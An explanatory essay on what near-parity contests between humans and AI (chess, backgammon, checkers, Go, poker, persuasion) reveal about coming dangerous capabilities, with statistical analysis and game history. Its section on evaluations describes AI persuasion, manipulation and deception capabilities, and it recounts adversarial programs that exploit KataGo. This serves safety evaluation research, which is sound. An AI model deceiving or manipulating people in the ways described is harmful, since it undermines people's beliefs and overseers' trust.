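# How much near-parity contests between humans and AI tell us about dangerous capabilities to come

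## What a near-parity contest is and what people conclude from it

Researchers have long measured AI by having programs compete against people at chess, Go and debate, and lately at persuading a listener in conversation. A near-parity contest is a direct comparison between a human and an AI on a single task in which neither is clearly better, whether the AI draws, narrowly wins or narrowly loses.

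When a machine nearly matches a champion, people tend to conclude that it will soon surpass everyone. For a board game, that is only a forecast about the game. But in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious damage, the task may be persuading or deceiving people, so the same forecast is a warning of possible harm.

Chess supplied the pattern for how people interpret near-parity contests. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled being world champion in the years when computers "challenged, then surpassed" human players; IBM's machine Deep Blue beat him in 1997. His phrasing makes the challenge sound like the first stage of the defeat. Forecasts about persuasion follow a similar pattern. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which Tadepalli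 (2026) quotes and disputes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, places AI's powers of social influence within the human range today and thinks they could soon exceed it. Linch treats the second claim as needing its own argument, whereas people who reason more loosely infer it from the close result alone.

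It can't do all the work, because the inference also needs three premises that usually go unstated:

1. The result measures the true gap between the AI and the person.

2. AI is improving fast on this task.

3. Superiority in the contest carries over to the harm that people fear.

A match result may misstate the true gap between human and AI if the match is short or if its rules, such as time limits, message length or choice of topic, favour one side. A short match has a wide margin of error, and a champion can have a bad day. The AI can also be stronger than its score, because testers may fail to get its best performance. Doing so takes skilled prompting, extra training and tools, work that researchers call elicitation. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been around for many months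 before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly.

A single result cannot show how fast a program is improving. A program that hasn't improved in ten years can get the same score as one that learned the game last month. Finding the rate takes at least two measurements of the same thing at different times. One also needs some reason to think that there is room to improve beyond the champion's level. In chess there evidently is, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports no known upper bound on performance. This is less obvious for persuasion, since a listener can always refuse to be persuaded, or just leave. Linch thinks AI can become significantly more persuasive than the best humans, and much of the disagreement about persuasion is over whether this is right.

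People also draw conclusions from the contest about the world outside it. Tadepalli points out that participants in an experiment have signed up to pay attention, unlike a voter on a doorstep. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk after release. In an earlier essay, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also distinguishes laboratory results from real-world ones and doubts that the lead holds outside the laboratory. But a contest can also understate a danger, because it typically scores one conversation at a time, while a program that is merely as good as a hired canvasser can hold thousands at once.

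The conclusion needs all three premises. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three being true a chance of about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If a premise fails, AI may still surpass everyone at the task, but the close match would not be a good reason to expect it.

### First win, crossover and lasting superiority

"AI beats humans" can describe at least three different things. A *first win* is the first time an AI system beats a top human in a recognised match. It happens on a specific date and requires one opponent, an organiser and possibly some luck. *Crossover* is the point at which the best AI becomes better on average than a chosen human group. Locating it requires choosing the group and running many games or trials. *Lasting superiority* means that AI reliably beats the best humans in repeated tests under ordinary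 conditions.

Deep Blue's victory was a first win. AI Impacts, a research project on AI progress, cautions that it did not show that the machine was the stronger player overall.

Ordinary conditions include opponents who have studied the machine to find its weak spots. A forum post, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, distinguishes programs that win in normal play but lose to tactics devised specially against them from programs that win even then. One reply illustrates why this matters with an AI that beats some opponent 95 per cent of the time, when the best human manages 90. If nobody is trying to exploit the AI, it is better than the human. Against a hostile opponent, it matters where the other 5 per cent lies and whether the opponent can steer the game there. The same reply suggests replacing the single verdict with two names: the highest-ranked person whom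 the AI beats more than 40 per cent of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats the AI more than 60 per cent of the time. The cut-offs are arbitrary, as the reply says, but the two names would be much more informative than "human-level".

The *human range* is the span of performance from an untrained person to the best human on a given measure. For chess, AI Impacts puts it at roughly 800 to 2882 on the Elo scale, which predicts the expected result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specific group of people, which testers compare with an AI system's performance. It is a single point in the human range, or at most a small part of it.

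An invented case shows how these can differ. Two players bargain by text over a pot of money, and a player's score is the average share they win against a fixed panel of opponents. Untrained people average 35 per cent, professional negotiators 50, and the world champion 62, so the human range runs from 35 to 62. A program called Haggler averages 54. It plays the champion in a televised three-round match and wins two rounds.

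That 2–1 result is both a first win and a near-parity contest. Haggler has passed the crossover with professional negotiators (54 against 50), but its average is still well below the champion's, which three rounds were too few to reveal. Some weeks later, amateurs discover that Haggler gives way whenever an opponent threatens to leave the chat and start beating it routinely, so it is far from having lasting superiority. These events can also come in a different order. If no broadcaster had organised the match, Haggler would have passed the crossover with professionals without a first win, and probably without headlines.

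### Which humans

Haggler is better than one group of people but not another, and real tests draw on very different groups, so matching the "human baseline" can mean quite different things. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which a rule and a goal may conflict, used crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. It asked for workers aged 23 or over with work experience, and had seven of them judge each of 1,200 scenarios. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two of them attempt each task.

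The meaning of a tie also depends on which human score is the baseline. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task. That attempt is never worse than the average one, so matching it is stronger evidence of capability than matching the average expert.

Persuasion researchers have recruited increasingly skilled people to compare with AI, sometimes within one project. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the human persuaders range from laypeople to professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Linch's scale for persuasion goes from the median person to the median professional at work, then to the human peak, then to the superhuman. The examples of the peak are people like Bill Clinton talking politics in person, who are hard to recruit for an online experiment. A debating champion is the best available stand-in, though debating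 before judges is not quite the same skill as persuading one skeptical stranger.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a graded scale of performance for AI in general. According to the summary in *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, the grades above the lowest require a system to surpass 50, 90, 99 and 100 per cent of skilled people. The comparison population matters because surpassing half of all trained negotiators is much harder than surpassing half of all adults. If a report gives a percentile without naming the population, readers have to guess which one it used.

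Reports of these contests often give no human score, or scores for only one kind of person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to trace how long machines took to get from the worst human performance to the best, but some programs had been tested only against experts, so they were hard to compare with beginners or average people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. It found that 52 give no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 states the time limit for its human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, calls for details that are usually missing: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

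### What persuasion and deception evaluations are for

An evaluation is an organised test of an AI model. Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers needed dangerous-capability evaluations, a new kind, to test whether a model has skills that could cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if it pursued goals its developers did not intend. They distinguished this from whether the model is inclined to use those skills, which needs separate tests. Their list of dangerous capabilities included persuasion and deception. They described a persuasive model as one that can shape people's beliefs, even towards false ones, and get people to do things they would not otherwise do. A deceptive model can construct believable falsehoods, predict how a lie will affect a person, keep track of what it must withhold, and pass for a human.

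Persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap, and papers define them differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It treats manipulation as the harmful kind, which bypasses the person's ability to reason, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves "persuasion" for honest influence, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. A survey by Park and colleagues, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines deception more broadly, as "the systematic production of false beliefs in others" in pursuit of something other than the truth, and counts flattery and bluffing in games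 as examples.

These distinctions are hard to capture in a score. The usual measure is the persuasive effect, which is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a persuader causes compared with a control group, usually in percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure can reflect both honest and manipulative influence. So when an AI out-persuades a person, we can't tell from the margin alone whether it argued better or manipulated people.

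Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so a program can mark them. Persuasion has no answer key. As Akbulut and colleagues put it, manipulation succeeds only if a human actually changes their view, and a benchmark that tests the model alone cannot observe that. The test therefore needs live listeners, and once they are there it is natural to have a person try to persuade some of them as well. The better reason for including a human persuader is that an effect of eight percentage points is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the topic and on how firmly the listeners already held their views. If a competent person manages seven points on the same topic with similar listeners, the tester learns that the model was about as persuasive as that person. The comparison also helps testers judge what a model would add for propagandists and fraudsters, who can already hire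 people.

Not every evaluation has this second arm, with a human persuader. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues only read information cards, so the experiment can show whether a conversation with the model has an effect beyond the cards, but not whether a conversation with a person would have had the same effect. Of seven representative experiments that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, three have a human baseline, about the same proportion as in the *HumanVQA* audit. But persuasion results lose more of their meaning without a human baseline than other results do.

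### Early warning, false alarms and missed warnings

Developers want to know about a dangerous skill before a model fully has it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing weaker models ahead of a large training run, so that after a worrying result the developer can still alter the training method, train a smaller model, or delay the run. They also want tests that span a wide range of difficulty, to track progress towards a possible danger level. Some developers and regulators have since set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said extra safeguards apply. A tie with skilled people is an attractive warning sign because it is easy to understand and, at least when progress is gradual, comes before clear superiority.

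Signals of this kind can be wrong in either direction, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

A false alarm delays or restricts a product and takes attention from other risks. In persuasion, the restriction can do further harm, because efforts to reduce manipulation could also make a model less useful, for instance as a teacher. Repeated false alarms presumably make people slower to believe the next alarm. A missed warning leads a developer to release a dangerous model under what Shevlane and colleagues call a false sense of security. Sometimes the release is irreversible, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

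Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed warning, and suppose for simplicity that precautions work. Taking a precaution is then the better bet when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed warning is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 5 per cent. A precaution that wastes little if the alarm is false, such as another round of tests, can therefore make sense on quite weak evidence, while halting a training run needs much stronger evidence.

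Nearly every system that improves gradually and ends up far ahead of people will be roughly level with them at some point. How far a near-parity result should move *p* therefore depends on how often systems that later stall produce one too.

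## What a single match can and cannot show

A program that has stalled below the champion will still get a close result now and then, because chance plays a large part in any short match. The Elo rating makes it possible to work out how large. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

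Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 rating points raises the expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* also gives the inverse, *d* = 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)), which turns a score E into an estimated lead *d*. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million tournament games and found it largely accurate. The formula's main omission is the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points.

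A six-game match that ends 3.5–2.5, the score by which Deep Blue beat Kasparov, gives the winner 58.3 per cent of the points. The best single estimate of the winner's rating lead is therefore 400 × log10(3.5/2.5), or about 58 rating points. When about a third of games end in draws, the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the average over six games has a standard error of 0.4/√6, or 0.163. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which puts the winner's true expected score anywhere from 26 to 90 per cent and the rating difference between roughly −180 and +390. The winner could be much the stronger player, or could lose a longer match badly.

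In *Estimating ELO difference*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, H G Muller gives a rule of thumb for the error in a measured Elo difference. The 95 per cent margin is roughly 560/√N points for N games, as long as the score lies between 25 and 75 per cent. That comes to about 180 points for ten games, 56 for a hundred and 18 for a thousand.

Small leads are therefore very hard to detect. A player who wins 55 per cent of win-or-lose games is only 35 points stronger, about what the white pieces are worth. Suppose a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead (the test's "power") and accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a lead when there is none. The number of games needed is

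N = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

where 0.5 and 0.497 are the standard deviations of one game for an even player and a 55 per cent winner. In a match of six such games, the stronger player comes out ahead only 44 per cent of the time.

Large leads take far fewer games to detect. About 27 are enough for a lead of 200 points with the same power. But even winning every game proves little if the match is very short. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, won all three of its games against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A player who wins only 29 per cent of games would win three out of three about once in forty attempts. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, also cautions that the match did not show AlphaGo to be better overall, and uses other games as further evidence. A version released that October beat the May version in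 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11 per cent of games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. This argument assumes that the results of two pairings can be combined to predict a third, which isn't always true. *Ludometrics* (2018) points out that in some games A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

A close result also doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the prediction site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so two equal teams would produce a difference at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. The margin of error calculated from those two numbers is about six points either way, so a real lead of five points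 for either team would fit the data. But the bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and this result makes a gap of that size very unlikely now.

### From a gap to a date

The simplest forecast of when the AI will overtake the human divides what remains of the gap by the speed at which it is closing:

time to crossover = gap / rate of improvement

Suppose a ten-game match ends 5–5. The estimated rating gap is zero, plus or minus about 180 points. If the program gains 40 points a year, the crossover could lie anywhere from four and a half years ago to four and a half years from now. At 400 points a year, the same error shifts the date by less than six months, and who won hardly matters. So a close match is good evidence of an imminent crossover mainly when progress is fast, and a single match doesn't measure the rate of progress.

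Matches are also a poor way to measure the rate of progress. Two ten-game matches held a year apart each have a margin of error of 180 Elo points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 250 (180 × √2). A gain of 40 points would be too small to detect. Long series of games measure the rate much better. AI Impacts reports that chess programs gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. *Historic trends in chess AI* found that progress from 1984 to 2018 was mostly regular, with one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress. Someone in the middle of that period could have extrapolated the trend with some confidence.

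Other tasks have fit the formula less well. In Wilson's series, the bots' score against the professionals was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. By mid-2025 the gap was, if anything, widening, so the formula gave no crossover date. But in spring 2026 the score was −1.25.

### How far one result should move a forecast

A forecaster who already has a trend should combine it with the match, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If both have errors that follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

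new estimate = trend + *w* × (match − trend)

where *w* is the trend's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, and a variance is a standard deviation squared.

Suppose a program's past ratings put it 100 points behind the champion, with a standard deviation of 50, and it then draws a ten-game match. The match alone puts the gap at zero, with a standard deviation of about 90 (half the margin of 180). The match result therefore gets a weight of 2,500/(2,500 + 8,100), or 0.24, and the new estimate is 76 points behind. If the program gains 40 points a year on the champion, the expected crossover moves seven months closer, from 2.5 years away to about 1.9, whereas the headline result alone would put it at today.

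A drawn match of a thousand games would have brought the estimate to about 3 points behind. A vaguer trend would also move the estimate closer to the match result. If the trend's standard deviation were 300 points, the ten-game draw would have a weight of 0.92 and the estimate would be 8 points behind, with a margin of about 170 either way. Persuasion is closer to this case than chess is, because researchers have few comparable measurements from earlier years. It is reasonable to give a single result more weight there, but the resulting estimate is rough.

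A draw does not change the odds that the program has stopped improving, because a program that has stopped at the champion's level is as likely to draw as one that has reached that level and is still improving.

### Why matches come out close

The calculations so far treat the date of the match as random, but organisers tend to stage a match when they expect it to be close, since few sponsors will pay for a one-sided one. In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) measured the skill gap between opponents in steps, with a one-step advantage meaning the stronger side wins 73 per cent of the time. Typical opponents in online chess were 1.17 steps apart, while captive hyenas competing for dominance were about 100 apart. Jerdee and Newman conjecture that the gaps in games are small because players and spectators prefer even matches.

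Legal scholars have studied a similar effect in lawsuits. As *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* explains, George Priest and Benjamin Klein recognised that some disputes are more likely to settle than others, so the cases that reach trial are not a random sample. They also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials under certain conditions, but that claim has much weaker support. Selection probably works the same way in contests between people and machines, making close results more common without guaranteeing them. If so, a close score partly reflects how well the organisers timed the contest, and it should change a forecast less than the same score in a test held on a fixed schedule, such as the seasonal contests at Metaculus.

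Match conditions can also create parity or hide it. In an experiment described on the Chess Programming Wiki, doubling the thinking time of the chess program Komodo was worth 144 points in games of about ten seconds a side, and still 51 points when it already had about twenty minutes. An organiser who halved a program's time could wipe out most of the 58-point lead in the six-game example. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists other conditions that can favour one side, including what each player can perceive, how quickly and precisely it can act, how much practice and ready-made knowledge it has, and whether it gets tired or nervous. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for instance, beat professional players of the video game StarCraft II in private while it could observe the whole map at once. Its developers then made it move a camera around the map, as people must, and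 it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. This change makes the two results hard to compare, although one loss isn't enough to show that the camera made the difference.

The result also depends on who represents each side. Wilson's top ten bots nearly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest can be completely fair unless the machine is practically a human being. A safety test should probably aim to resemble the use people are worried about rather than to be fair. Slowing a chatbot to human typing speed makes its contest with a human persuader fairer, but a fraudster would not slow it down.

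Luck also affects results, and how much it does so varies a great deal from game to game. Jerdee and Newman model it as a chance α that a coin toss decides the game, with skill deciding the rest. Suppose a program would win 90 per cent of games on skill alone, but a coin toss decides half of them. It would then win 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 70 per cent. Applying the Elo formula to that score gives a lead of about 147 points, although the lead on skill alone is 382. When opponents are well matched, it is hard to tell from their results whether there was a lot of luck or only a small difference in skill, because both produce similar scores.

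Poker involves a lot of both skill and luck, and the result of a single hand is close to arbitrary. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. Claudico lost by a margin that poker players consider huge, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

Finally, people adapt to a machine once they have time to study it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, though it didn't play Go well itself. Human experts could learn the method and win consistently without a computer's help. KataGo's developer then trained it against such attacks. According to *Can Go AIs be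 adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. A first match usually takes place before anyone has had a chance to look for such weaknesses, so it can't establish lasting superiority.

People can learn from machines too. Backgammon experts, for example, changed some of their standard openings after watching the program TD-Gammon play. A human baseline recorded years ago misses any such improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, who last gave forecasts in 2024. The institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. Good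 Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters of 2026 may be better than those of 2024, partly because they can use AI themselves.

### Getting more out of the same games

Organisers can remove much of the luck without playing more games. In a duplicate deal, they deal each hand twice, in separate rooms, and give the program's cards from one room to a human in the other, so neither side gains from a good deal. Chess testers similarly play each opening twice, with the colours reversed. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that the usual error formula can overstate the uncertainty of such paired games, and therefore the number of games a tester needs.

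Variance reduction estimates how much of a result was due to luck and subtracts it. Suppose a player wins 12 chips with a pair of aces, and a prior estimate says that aces are worth 10 chips more than an average hand. The adjusted result is 2 chips. Over many hands the adjustments average zero, so they favour neither player, but the adjusted results vary much less. If the correlation between the luck estimate and the raw result is 0.9, the best adjustment leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the variance, so testers need only about a fifth as many hands. Good poker players also randomise their choices. If testers know a program's strategy, they can use AIVAT, a method introduced by Burch and colleagues, to correct for the luck in those choices as well as in the cards, and to average over the other private cards the program might have held. In two-player no-limit poker this can cut the number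 of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

The luck estimates must be fixed before anyone looks at the results, because estimates chosen afterwards could be made to support any conclusion. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) demonstrated this with 10,000 hands played by professionals and the program Pluribus. When the estimates were chosen after the fact to make the adjusted results vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players regard a tenth of a big blind per hand as immense, and the players cannot all have won, since one player's winnings are another's losses. Estimates tuned to a different target gave overwhelming statistical evidence that the same player had both won and lost. An honest use of the method had shown that Pluribus was stronger than its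 opponents, even though it finished with a loss.

A third remedy is to score each move. A six-game chess match produces six results, but each player makes a couple of hundred moves. A chess program can estimate how much each move weakens the player's position, and analysts can convert the average loss into a rating. This uses far more of the information in the match, but it requires a program stronger than both players. It also measures how accurately someone played, which is not quite the same as how often they win. For example, a player who sets traps for a particular opponent may get low scores for moves that work.

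### When the outcome is a changed mind

Persuasion has no judge of that kind, so researchers measure listeners' attitudes, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The same error calculations apply. If listeners' final answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a tester who wants to detect a two-point difference between an AI and a human persuader, again with 80 per cent power, needs about 2,450 listeners for each persuader. Asking listeners for their opinions beforehand works like variance reduction. If their first and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls to about 880. Testers cannot use a duplicate deal, because a listener who has heard one persuader no longer comes fresh to the other.

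The bigger change is that the scale has an upper limit. A chess program's rating can always rise another 200 points, but a listener who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10. Imagine 100 listeners who all reject a proposal, 70 of whom would not change their minds for anyone. A human expert wins over 24 of the other 30, and an AI wins over 28. If nobody in a control group changes their mind, the persuasive effects are 24 and 28 percentage points, which looks like near-parity. Yet the human's odds of winning over a persuadable listener are 4 to 1 and the AI's are 14 to 1, a difference of about 218 Elo points. Researchers call this compression near the top of a scale a ceiling effect. The audience vote in IBM's 2019 debate between a machine and a champion debater had the same weakness, since a side that starts with most of the audience has few people left to win over.

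The gap-over-rate formula also fails when there is a ceiling. If the AI's effect had been growing by four points a year, a straight-line forecast would put it at 32 next year, though only 30 listeners can be moved. The ceiling limits the potential for harm, because an AI that close to it can do little more damage in each conversation of this kind, however skilled it becomes. But the ceiling may be much higher on another topic, or with listeners whose views are less settled. Experimenters can check whether a ceiling kept the result close by repeating the comparison on questions where more people are undecided. If the AI then pulls clearly ahead, the first result was close because both persuaders had few people left to convince.

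## Backgammon, checkers and chess: close results that took years to become superiority

In 1979 a computer program beat the world backgammon champion. Another came close to beating the world checkers champion in 1992, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Programs became reliably better than any human about four years after these matches in checkers, nine in chess and twenty in backgammon.

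A close result is a good signal if the program is about as strong as the champion and lasting superiority follows within roughly five years. If superiority takes much longer, the signal is early. If the program is still clearly the weaker player, the signal is false, even if another program overtakes people later.

### Backgammon

Backgammon players race to move their pieces off the board by rolling dice, and can block the opponent's pieces or send them back. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game.

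BKG 9.8, a program that Hans Berliner developed at Carnegie Mellon University, played Luigi Villa in Monte Carlo in July 1979, a day after Villa won the world title. The match was played to seven points for $5,000, and BKG won 7–1. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called this the most important result so far in contests between machines and humans. A backgammon columnist was also impressed, and in Backgammon Galore's *The Computers* recalled an earlier machine making a move that guaranteed it would lose a triple game. The columnist felt sure that "such nonsense would not happen" any more.

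Berliner acknowledged that the score proved little. The match lasted only five games, of which BKG won four, and it got the rest of its points from doubled stakes. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of winning a seven-point match against a world-class opponent. The bookmakers offered 3 to 2 for a bet on the machine, which implies a chance of at most 40 per cent. A program as good as Villa would have won half the time, so Villa's equal was only one and a half times as likely to win as a good intermediate player. Someone who had given BKG a 10 per cent chance of being Villa's equal, and otherwise took it for a good intermediate player, should have raised that chance to about 14 per cent after the match.

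In *Computer Backgammon* (*Scientific American*, 1980), Berliner went through the games one by one and thought BKG was lucky to win two of them. In the third game, it accepted a double it should have declined, and Villa was winning until bad rolls forced him to expose a piece. In the fifth, BKG was behind in the race to bring its pieces home, but over twelve turns it rolled 31 more steps than Villa. By Berliner's figure for the standard deviation of a single roll, luck that good comes about one time in fourteen. Even then, BKG had only about a 20 per cent chance of winning, but it rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces.

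Villa may not have taken his opponent seriously at first. BKG ran on a computer at Carnegie Mellon and sent its moves by satellite to a robot, which had got tangled in the stage curtain at the tournament's opening ceremony. Players knew that the backgammon machines then on sale were weak and saw no reason to expect more from this one. But Berliner pointed out that, with $5,000 at stake, even a world champion had reason to play seriously.

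The moves are better evidence of skill than the score. BKG failed to make the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, though only one of those mistakes caused it any trouble. Berliner also had the program choose moves in Villa's positions, and it matched Villa's play in 51 of 80 cases. He judged its choice clearly better in one of the other 29 and clearly worse in seven, and left the rest for stronger players to judge. He concluded that Villa had played better, and told Villa right after the match that they both knew who was the better player.

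Berliner rated BKG as an advanced intermediate player and expected his planned improvements to make it difficult for even the best players to beat. A decade later, no program had got that far. Neurogammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained on recorded expert games, won the 1989 Computer Olympiad at a level of play that *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes as strong intermediate. Tesauro also reported an estimate by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players, so its win over Villa was a misleading sign of its strength.

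Real parity came with a different method. Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, was a neural network that learned to judge positions by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The stronger versions also used some features of a position that Tesauro had designed by hand, and the later ones trained on as many as 1.5 million games. They played several series against leading humans:

| Version | Date | Opponents | Games | Net points for TD-Gammon | Points per game |
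|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | Several top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1993 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1990s | Neil Kazaros | 20 | +6 | +0.30 |
| 3.0 | 1998 | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

On these scores, TD-Gammon caught up with the best humans but never clearly passed them. Robertie trailed until the last game of the 40-game session, when he edged ahead. Version 3.0 finished its 120 games two points behind.

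Analysts got a different answer by examining individual moves. In a computer *rollout*, a program takes the position after each candidate move and plays it to the end thousands of times, with new dice each time. The move with the best average result counts as correct, and a mistake is measured by how far its average falls short. This method removes almost all the effect of luck in the original match.

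Davis and Tesauro each analysed their 100 games and concluded that TD-Gammon might well have played better than any human, apart from one terrible decision to raise the stake to eight points. That decision lowered its expected score by 0.9 points and probably lost it the match, since winning and losing a game at that stake are sixteen points apart and the final margin was eight. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a more extensive rollout study that Tesauro published in 2002. In that study, version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving pieces and a "slight edge" in doubling.

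A TD-Gammon rollout evaluates the program's moves using the program's own play, so its own errors could affect the result. Tesauro argued that experts had found rollouts trustworthy in most ordinary positions, even when the program doing them was only of intermediate strength, although less so for doubling decisions. Players also tested the program's ideas in games against each other. For thirty years nearly every expert had played certain opening rolls by deliberately exposing a piece to try to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured a safer move. A few top players tried it after 1992 and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had virtually disappeared.

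Programs' lasting superiority in backgammon therefore dates from about 1998, and there was solid published evidence for it by 2002. TD-Gammon's near-tie with Robertie in 1993 was a good sign of what was coming. Match scores alone would have been misleading, since BKG won its match despite being the weaker player, and TD-Gammon 3.0 lost its longest match when it was probably better than its opponent.

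### Checkers

Checkers, or draughts, has no dice, but its experts draw most of their games, so even a long match may have only a few decisive results. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a game against Robert Nealey, and many people wrongly concluded from that win that computers had mastered checkers. IBM's newsletter described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to a history by Jonathan Schaeffer, quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it.

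Schaeffer's own program, Chinook, was a much more serious contender. He and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on it in 1989, and the next year it qualified to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley. The checkers federations refused to sanction a match for the human title and created a separate "man-machine" championship instead. Tinsley was perhaps the most dominant champion in any game. Counts of his losses since 1950 range from three to seven games.

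Tinsley and Chinook met in London in August 1992 for a match of up to 40 games. The University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley* gives the result as four wins for Tinsley, two for Chinook and 33 draws. Two equal players will split six decisive games 4–2 or more unevenly about 69 per cent of the time. Tinsley's lead was therefore little evidence that he was stronger, although his record over the previous four decades certainly was.

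Two of Tinsley's four wins also owed something to unusual circumstances. Chinook was leading by two wins to one when it froze 27 minutes into the 18th game. Players had to make 20 moves an hour, and Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) recounts that Schaeffer's team could not revive the program and had to resign. Tinsley then won the 25th game. *The doctor brings Chinook down to earth* (Hartston, 1992) reports that the programmers altered Chinook to improve its chances when it was one win behind with two games left. It lost the 39th game. Without the crash and that final loss, the score was two wins each.

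Tinsley told Sports Illustrated that jet lag and gruelling games had left him sleepless and exhausted in the first week, when Chinook scored both of its wins. Hartston thought the match had proved that Tinsley was still the best player in the world. Chinook's team broadly agreed, comparing their program to an arrogant young master who still made mistakes. Halfway through the match, Schaeffer told The Independent that a win would be like climbing Everest, a milestone with no scientific value.

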